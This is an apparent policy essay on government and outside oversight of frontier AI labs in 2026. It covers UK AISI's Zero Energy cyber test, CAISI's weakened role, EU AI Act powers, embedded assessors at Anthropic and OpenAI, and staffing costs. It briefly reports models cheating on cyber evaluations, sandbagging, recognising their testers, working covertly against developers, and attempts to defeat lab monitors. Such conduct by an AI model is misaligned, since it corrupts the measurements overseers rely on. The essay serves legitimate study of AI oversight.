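On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with a private security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier simulation of a small, weakly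 defended network.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfiguration affected the test. UK AISI nevertheless considered its results a minimum estimate of what the models could do. The models may well be more capable than they showed, but nobody can work out from this test how often they would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for an attack.

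OpenAI had already placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber ability when it launched the model, and UK AISI agreed. This independent confirmation is valuable because a lab has a commercial interest in how people see its models. It also let British officials act without relying on a company's word, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses.

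UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model within about a week. Four days of testing may be enough to discover that a model can do something dangerous, but hardly enough to find out why or to test a remedy.

### How complete is a test of a finished model?

Even skilled testers can misjudge what a model can do. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Some kinds of cheating could lead testers who look only at a model's score to credit it with an ability it lacks. The institute also studies "sandbagging," in which a model deliberately underperforms, and has run exercises to compare ten ways of detecting it.

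Models may also work out who is testing them. In an experiment published in April 2026, an AI agent in a closed test environment identified UK AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. UK AISI had taken precautions against this. A model that recognizes its tester might behave differently than it would for a customer, so passing a test is less reassuring for a model than for a pump or a valve.

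Models are also improving faster than UK officials expected. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his staff had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had not expected a model to solve the test until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). UK AISI now needs a harder test to measure the difference between these models and the next ones. If building it takes another five months, the labs may release several models in that time.

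The tests still have value, because testing is much better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than at proving that it lacks one. The testers reported what they saw the two models do, and neither cheating nor sandbagging could account for a real break-in.

### Who listens to CAISI?

CAISI's history in 2026 shows that a government can have expertise and make little use of it. In April the White House removed the office's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer called Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, highly respected, and reported that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the office still had no permanent leader.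 Directors of Naval Reactors, by contrast, have eight-year terms.

During this time the government made two of its most important decisions yet about frontier models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI was only marginally involved in either decision. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But in Transformer's account, the result depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

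Transformer's account argues for a stronger CAISI and relies partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot see everything the advisers read. Still, while the Bell group worried about officials who cannot judge the advice they get, Transformer describes the opposite problem. The officials apparently had good technical advice from their own staff, but nothing required them to consider it. NASA's managers were in a similar position during *Columbia*'s last flight.

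The export controls also give the US government some power over frontier models. The Commerce Department could block a model's release to foreign customers, a stronger measure than anything UK AISI can take. CAISI is part of the same department but does not hold that power. Unlike at Naval Reactors, the people who studied the technology did not make the decision.

The administration also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The NIST website still lists some releases since June, including work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. In July, CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable in cybersecurity than the leading American models.

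Nearly all the individual models with assessments on NIST's list for 2025 and 2026 are Chinese. The latest published results on American models date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so CAISI can download and test these models without permission. Its report on an earlier version of GLM covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and combines CAISI's own measurements with figures from the developer. CAISI may know just as much about American models, but the public has had little chance to check.

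By November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press. Supporters thought this might bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics feared that political staff would soften its findings to please the industry. Both could be right. Reports that reach the president have more influence, but they are less useful if CAISI's staff worry about giving unwelcome answers.

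Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorize $20 million, a small increase, and order a study of whether the office should have more authority or leave NIST. Legal status would make CAISI harder for an administration to abolish, and that stability might help it recruit. But legal status would not require the labs to submit their models or the White House to take the results seriously.

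UK AISI has no more legal power over the labs than CAISI does, but it is much closer to its government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 the government named her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On November 29 the institute wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Burnham said the same day that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

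This influence is limited because most of the labs that UK AISI tests are American, and persuading the British government does not settle what those companies do. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) suggests that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament turned it into a regulator, it could demand access, but the labs might become more guarded about what they volunteered.

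### What the European Union can demand

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the other two lack. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies must document how they built such a model, including the training methods, the origin of the data and the computing used, and give the documents to the AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

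The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin in August 2026, a year after the companies' duties. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can request access to the source code. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

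These powers resemble Naval Reactors' authority more closely than any the British or American government has over AI companies. The AI Office can require a company to answer its questions, and a company that refuses risks a large fine. But unlike Naval Reactors, which approves each design before a shipyard builds it, the AI Office has no general duty to approve a model before its release.

The right to request a document is also of little use without someone who can understand it. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, close to the number of technical staff at UK AISI. But the 125 included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, and only one of the office's five units was devoted to AI safety. The others covered areas such as compliance, research and helping European companies adopt AI. Such an office could end up checking only whether a lab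 has filed the right papers, as the Bell group saw agencies without technical criteria do. Independent experts could help if the office's own staff can judge their advice.

### Which kinds of knowledge does each body have?

The three bodies differ less in what they know about finished models than in how they could learn the rest.

| | What a finished model can do | How the lab trained it | What the lab is building next |
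|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement, but now publishes little about American ones | No legal right to know | No legal right to know |
| UK AISI | The fullest public record of tests | Mostly general research and what labs volunteer | Early access to some models shortly before release |
| EU AI Office | Can order an evaluation | Can demand documents | Must receive notice of very large models, but not of research plans |

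UK AISI knows a good deal about training in general. It has worked with Anthropic on how a small amount of malicious data can corrupt a model. It has also found that developers of biological models can make them safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though further training may undo this. Such research helps its staff ask a lab good questions, but it doesn't reveal which data went into GPT-6.2 Astra or what its developers rewarded.

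The institute has also tested some of the labs' internal safety systems. In July 2026 it described early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents. This work is closer to what a Naval Reactors field office does than testing a finished model, because it examines how the company works. But the testers came at the companies' invitation, which a field representative at Knolls or a shipyard does not need.

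On paper, the EU is in the best position to learn how a particular model was made. A lab's documents could show that it used far more computing power than before or changed its training methods. They are less likely to record an engineer's private doubts about a result, which a Naval Reactors official might hear about from a counterpart at the laboratory. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how well it uses them.

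All three bodies know least about models that companies have not yet released. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and this may happen before training is finished. Officials could learn from this that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover one that a lab keeps for its own research. UK AISI usually gets access to a new model only when it is nearly ready for customers.

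This matters more as labs use AI to develop better AI. Narayan said in December that models were improving partly because "AI is improving AI," and that this made them harder to defend against. If a lab's researchers use its best model for months before outsiders can buy it, a test just before release comes too late to inform decisions about that internal use. Embedded assessors, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, may be able to see such a model earlier.

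The British government's surprise at the Zero Energy result is a small example of this ignorance. Officials had tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023 and knew they were improving quickly, yet misjudged how soon a model would beat their hardest test. Better access to OpenAI's plans might have prepared them, but it might also have made little difference, since a lab's own engineers cannot always predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

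## Can outside experts working inside the labs close the gap?

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders examine how they develop their models, well before release. These embedded assessors work for private organizations and come at the labs' invitation. They can learn things that CAISI and UK AISI usually cannot, but the labs control much of what they may tell anyone else.

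The evaluation group Apollo Research argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A dangerous model could do harm inside the company before release. The risk also depends on the lab's procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo also argued that tests of nearly finished models could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development.

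### Six people at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a lab's systems and what the lab understands. The six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

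Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture from METR's assessors, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It encourages its staff to tell the assessors anything else they would tell a colleague working on alignment risks. METR also works with other labs, and Anthropic considers architecture especially damaging to leak and seldom relevant to risk. At Naval Reactors, design is one of the main things the government's engineers have to understand. Someone assessing an AI model may not need to know its architecture, since its behavior and training records can reveal a good deal, but Anthropic decides when to make an exception.

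METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require redactions in categories defined in advance, and that Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR can say publicly what access it received. Anthropic's other assessors have less access and weaker rights to publish.

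METR is funded mostly by donations. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies, though it uses substantial free access to their models. Anthropic is discussing trials of embedded assessment that METR and other nonprofits would fund themselves. Anthropic pays another assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but 春夏冬 reported that neither existed yet. Direct payment is in tension with Anthropic's own definition of independence, which rules out financial dependence on the lab, although Accenture is large enough to survive losing one customer.

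### What the public could not read

An assessment from November shows the value and limits of inside access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29. It saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and it interviewed researchers, but it did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

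According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders could not have known how close the figure was to two without access to the private version.

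Readers of METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) face a similar problem. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied.

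Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa reported that he defended them because the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. That is a serious reason, because publishing them could worsen the race that METR was measuring. But an official who has only the public version must take METR's conclusion largely on trust, and METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

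### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers during training, testing or internal use, and for whether OpenAI could detect this.
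- METR is studying misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. A second METR project would test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

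Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms for this kind of arrangement. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce cautions that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

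OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and its protocols include disclosure periods that can delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo says OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Two other restrictions may matter more. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But an engineer's private doubt about a training run is hard to establish independently, so the public may learn only that Apollo heard something it could not report.

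In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. He also said Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The agreements are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

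Even limited projects can be useful. METR's *Updates* describes exercises in which outside testers with deep access found gaps that a lab later took steps to close.

### Compared with a Naval Reactors field office

Like the Naval Reactors staff stationed at Bettis, Knolls and the shipyards, embedded assessors work where the engineers work and can ask questions before a product is finished, but they have much less power to act on the answers.

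| | Naval Reactors field offices | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | US government | Private nonprofit | Private evaluation group |
| Number | About 70 at each main laboratory in 2003 | Six | Six, for four months |
| Authority to stop work | Shipyard staff can stop unsafe work | None in the announced terms | None in the announced terms |
| Control of requirements | Naval Reactors writes them | The lab writes its own safety policies | The lab writes its own safety policies |
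| Whom they report to | The director of Naval Reactors | METR, which publishes with redactions | Apollo Research, which publishes with redactions |

Suppose an assessor discovers that a training run is rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes. The assessor can tell the lab's researchers, who may well stop the run, and can later publish a warning if the lab does nothing. A government representative in a shipyard could stop the work that day, and the shipyard could not object that it had never agreed to the standard.

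The assessors know about this weakness. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is harsher, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without the lab's approval. That concession answers part of the criticism but gave METR no say in what Anthropic does next.

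### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its METR team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators need someone close enough to notice trouble before it threatens the public. The METR team resembles these examiners in its access, but not in its authority.

Federal law lets an examiner of a national bank look into all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit. The agency behind them can fine the bank, remove its executives, or order it to stop an unsafe practice. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, so a bank may change course under this pressure without the public ever hearing of the problem. METR has none of these powers, but it can alert the public to a problem at a lab and hope that the lab changes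 course.

Legal powers have not always made examiners tough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff deferred too readily to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* reported on secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

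Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues provide better evidence in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). State and federal examiners alternate at many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two groups treated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources also played some part. An examiner can therefore be too lenient without being corrupt, because the examiner's employer has other priorities.

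AI assessors have their own reasons to be lenient. METR needs a lab's permission to return, even though it does not need the lab's money. Its staff also come from the same small profession as the people they assess. Bank regulators try to limit such pressures by rotating examiners and making senior ones wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These measures don't help much if the lab can decline to renew the agreement.

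### Making it compulsory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined legislation that would require frontier labs to accept evaluators inside the company, along with risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A lab could no longer send its assessors home, and a public authority would back their warnings, much as a bank regulator backs its examiners.

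David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. This can mean that regulators have come to serve the companies they regulate, or that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Both are reasonable worries about a plan from the head of a leading lab. Anthropic already has assessors in place, so it would meet the requirement more easily than a newcomer, and it might want the law to adopt terms it helped write. But a power to block training would bind Anthropic too, and the current voluntary system gives the labs more control over their assessors than the plan would. The charge is a better argument for keeping the labs out of the drafting and the choice of assessors than for leaving the arrangements voluntary.

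### A yardstick or another contractor?

Nieburg's yardstick was the government's own technical competence, which let it check what contractors told it. Private assessors can do some of this checking. In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, which had found a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and it doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. An official who read only Anthropic's report might have attributed the low risk to the lab's safeguards, but one who also read METR's review would know to ask about the risk again when the models improved.

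It is harder for officials to know when METR is wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the labs. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and labs do not make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Naval Reactors' field staff can compare a weld with a written specification, but an AI assessor often has to decide both what to measure and what the result means, so two competent assessors could study the same lab and disagree.

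A government needs its own experts to judge such a disagreement, and the assessors are competing with it to hire them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly five times CAISI's budget for the year, although the commitments may cover several years. Public bodies already depend on METR. UK AISI is one of its funders, and the EU AI Office pays it for help with methods of assessing the risk of losing control of AI. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and can probably judge METR's work, but the AI Office may find it harder because only one of its five units is a safety unit.

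The government has less authority over the outside experts at the labs than it would over its own contractors. The Air Force hires the Aerospace Corporation, receives its assessment of a rocket and decides whether to launch. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, and no official can order them to re-examine something. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the announced terms give officials no comparable right to see them.

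If a law like Amodei's passed, the government would face Kettl's three questions about the assessors. It could make those questions easier to answer by having two groups examine the same training run separately, much as Naval Reactors can ask one laboratory to review the other's work. It could also insist on reading the unredacted reports. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence.

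## Could a public body know enough to oversee frontier AI labs?

Even if a law embedded assessors in every frontier lab, officials would still have to judge the assessors' reports and decide how to respond. How much the officials would need to know depends on the task. Spotting weak evidence for a lab's claim takes much less knowledge than telling its researchers what to try next.

### Enough for what?

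Suppose a lab claims that its new model does not hide mistakes from users. A public body could respond by taking on four tasks that Naval Reactors performs for reactors.

| Task | What officials would have to work out | Naval Reactors' equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the lab's evidence | Whether the lab's tests could have caught a model that hides mistakes | Judging a laboratory's analysis of a valve |
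| Setting requirements | Which tests the lab must run, and how many hidden mistakes are too many | Writing the valve's specification |
| Approving a training run | Whether the planned rewards are likely to teach the model to hide mistakes | Approving a design before a shipyard builds it |
| Directing the research | Which training method the lab should try instead | Deciding which kind of reactor to develop |

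To check evidence, officials need to be able to rerun tests and read records of what the model did, as UK AISI's staff already do with finished models. To set requirements, they also have to choose how to measure each risk, and some risks have no good measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Two of the plan's main concerns are models escaping human control and AI speeding up its own development, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Even simpler definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

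OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing measures with the labs. Khan accepts that the labs have to contribute, because they employ most of the experts, but thinks the public body should write the final version. To do that, it needs staff who can tell when a company's suggestion would make a test too easy.

To approve a training run, officials would have to predict its result from a plan, which the lab's own engineers cannot always do. They would need to know what happened in earlier runs, including the failures. To direct the research, they would need good judgment about untried methods, so the best of them would have to be about as good as the lab's research leaders.

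OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power officials should have. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Letting companies ignore CAISI's advice is safer if the officials are incompetent, but it also means companies can ignore good advice.

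The current American system is voluntary. An executive order from June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the order covers and decides which ones meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Naval Reactors also writes and applies its own requirements, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews its reactors for new classes of ship.

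### What would it cost to match Naval Reactors?

In 2003 Naval Reactors had about one federal employee for every nine at its laboratories. At that ratio, a public body would need about 340 experts to oversee a hypothetical AI lab with 3,000 technical staff.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026) reports that the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. The federal pay cap is $195,200, and the Washington think tank IFP estimates that an expert paid at the cap costs the government about $350,000 a year including overhead. At that rate, 340 experts would cost $119 million a year. If they each earned $500,000 and overhead stayed the same in dollars, they would cost about $223 million.

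They would also need AI. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median AI use of the company's researchers at $2,400 a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, more than the pay of the person using it.

| Annual cost of overseeing one lab, millions of dollars | At federal pay | At lab pay |
|---|---|---|
| 340 experts, including overhead | 119 | 223 |
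| AI use at $2,400 a day each | 204 | 204 |
| Total | 323 | 427 |

The total is more than 20 times CAISI's budget for the year and about four or five times UK AISI's. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, so covering all of them would cost between $1.6 billion and $2.1 billion, less than the $2.39 billion the Department of Energy has requested for Naval Reactors. IFP calculates that if the United States devoted the same share of its budget to testing AI as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year on CAISI. At these rates, that would pay for covering about two labs.

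The AI bill is the least certain part of the estimate. In mid-August the same median was just over $600 a day (Fortune, 2026), which would have put the bill for 340 people at about $51 million. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found no sign of slow growth, and one more doubling after November would bring the bill to about $400 million. OpenAI's heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, and 340 people spending at that rate would cost nearly $2 billion a year.

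The figure could also be lower. Some of Naval Reactors' 620 employees were not engineers, so a body built the same way would have fewer than 340 heavy users of AI. People who check experiments may also need fewer AI agents than people who run them. But the example leaves out the cost of large experiments, and earlier budgets allowed very little for computing. IFP's most generous plan for CAISI sets aside 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $6 million. At $2,400 per person per day, that would cover about ten people's use of AI and leave nothing for testing models.

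A public body could not hire the most sought-after researchers at any plausible salary. Epoch AI estimates that a few earn over $30 million a year, so hiring one would cost twice CAISI's budget. But it may not need them, because its staff have to understand and question these researchers' work, not invent new methods.

Pay is one obstacle to recruitment. Another, Mahmood notes, is that experts who join the government may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Even so, more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the US Tech Force, a new federal program offering technical posts of one or two years, in its first month. Such posts could fill a testing office quickly, but Rickover told Congress that "complex jobs cannot be accomplished effectively with transients." A body of 340 people that replaced everyone every two years would have to train 170 newcomers a year.

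The number 340 should not be taken too seriously either, because it comes from an office that does all four tasks in a mature field. A body that only checked evidence might manage with a few dozen people per lab, and METR has six at Anthropic. One that approved training runs might need more people than Naval Reactors' ratio implies, because it would have less time to learn each new method.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

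War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* proposed an equivalent of Naval Reactors for the Navy's AI. That would be easier than overseeing the frontier labs, because the Navy would be directing work it was paying for, while the labs build their models mainly for other customers.

Labs also have a large head start over the government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up." Rickover's office, by contrast, helped create the nuclear workforce. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* describes a master's degree that Rickover arranged with MIT in 1949 and a one-year school that opened at Oak Ridge in 1950. The school produced about 100 graduates a year, and Westinghouse, General Electric and the shipyards all sent students, so the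 government's engineers had a say in what the contractors' engineers learned.

A public body for AI would have to do the reverse and hire people the labs had trained. Khan thinks this makes a revolving door close to unavoidable, and recommends cooling-off periods and rules barring people from decisions about their former employers. Rickover was stricter. He told one of his representatives at a contractor's site not to dine with the contractor's staff or even let their dogs become friends. That would be hard to ask of someone who had recently left a lab where their old colleagues still worked.

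The early nuclear contractors also depended on the government in a way the labs do not. By 1949 the world had produced about a shoebox of purified zirconium, a metal that looked promising for covering reactor fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission hired private companies to make more, but they were slow. In 1950 Rickover got permission to produce it at Bettis, with help from the federal Bureau of Mines, and invited bids from industry only after the process worked. By then his engineers knew what good zirconium was and how to make it. No public body has done the equivalent for frontier models, which the labs developed themselves and now sell on a large scale. Like General Motors in 1958, the labs have enough other customers to survive losing the government's business.

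Labs may still need a government's help with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that protecting a model's weights from determined foreign states may be impossible without government help. A government could reasonably ask to see more of a lab's work in return.

The speed of change is a harder problem. Reactor engineers' knowledge stays useful for decades, but at OpenAI the median researcher's use of AI roughly quadrupled between August and November 2026. By November, someone who had left the lab in the summer would be describing an outdated way of working.

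Labs also keep their strongest models and their methods private, though they did not always do so. In 2020 OpenAI published details of how it built and trained GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published research on how computing, data and design affect a model's abilities. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges labs to publish such information again and argues that the commercial and geopolitical risks are manageable. If labs will not do so voluntarily, a law could require them to disclose the information to officials in confidence, but producing officials with the experience to understand it would take much longer.

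### Could an overseer manage with less?

One reason for optimism is that checking work is often easier than producing it. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that building a model on the scale of the leading companies' can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a group could evaluate existing models with a few million dollars' worth of computing a year. Naval Reactors similarly leaves most of the calculations to its laboratories.

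Checking a lab's claims is easier than building its models, but how much easier depends on the claim. An official can watch a model find a flaw in software, but tests alone cannot prove that the model never deceives anyone when it thinks nobody is looking. To check that claim, the official has to judge the lab's whole argument, including how the lab trained the model and what other explanations it ruled out. The official never has to build a model, but must know enough to have designed the tests.

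AI can do some of the checking. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. Overseeing a lab is more like monitoring a training run than writing that software. If agents could search a lab's records and flag anything unusual, a small staff could cover much more of the lab's work than Naval Reactors' ratio suggests.

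But a person still has to find the 21 percent of cases in which the agent failed, and a body with few experts would struggle to do that. It is also easier to notice that a run has stalled than to notice that it is teaching a model to deceive people. And the best agents come from the companies being examined. A public body could reduce this last problem by having one company's model examine another company's work. It would probably have to run the model on its own secure computers, because no lab would want a rival's model reading its training records on the rival's servers.

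Governments can also compel access. RAND sets out several ways to enforce security standards for AI, including binding rules for high-risk developers and a program that authorizes companies to sell AI to federal agencies. A government could require inspections through the authorization program, but only of companies that want its business enough to accept them. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements because officials would develop expertise by collecting and analyzing the reports. Naval Reactors' engineers have learned partly from decades of letters and test results. A public body should therefore ask for access early, before it can make full use of what it receives.

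The US government has so far relied mostly on requests. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

A well-funded public body with good access and heavy use of AI could probably learn to check the labs' evidence and set sensible requirements. It is much less likely that one could soon direct a lab's research. Proposed institutions differ partly in how far they try to go from the first role toward the second.

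### A larger CAISI

The simplest proposal is to give CAISI more money. IFP thinks CAISI could do a minimal version of its assigned work for $26 million a year and all of it for $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million. Transformer reports that House members tried to bring the narrower bill that advanced in June closer to that figure, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million.

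With $84 million, CAISI would roughly match UK AISI. The main programs in IFP's plan come to $52 million. At $350,000 per person, that would pay for about 150 people at most, or 30 for each of the five labs. That would be enough people to test models regularly and develop better standards, but too few to follow every important training decision at the five companies, even if the companies allowed it.

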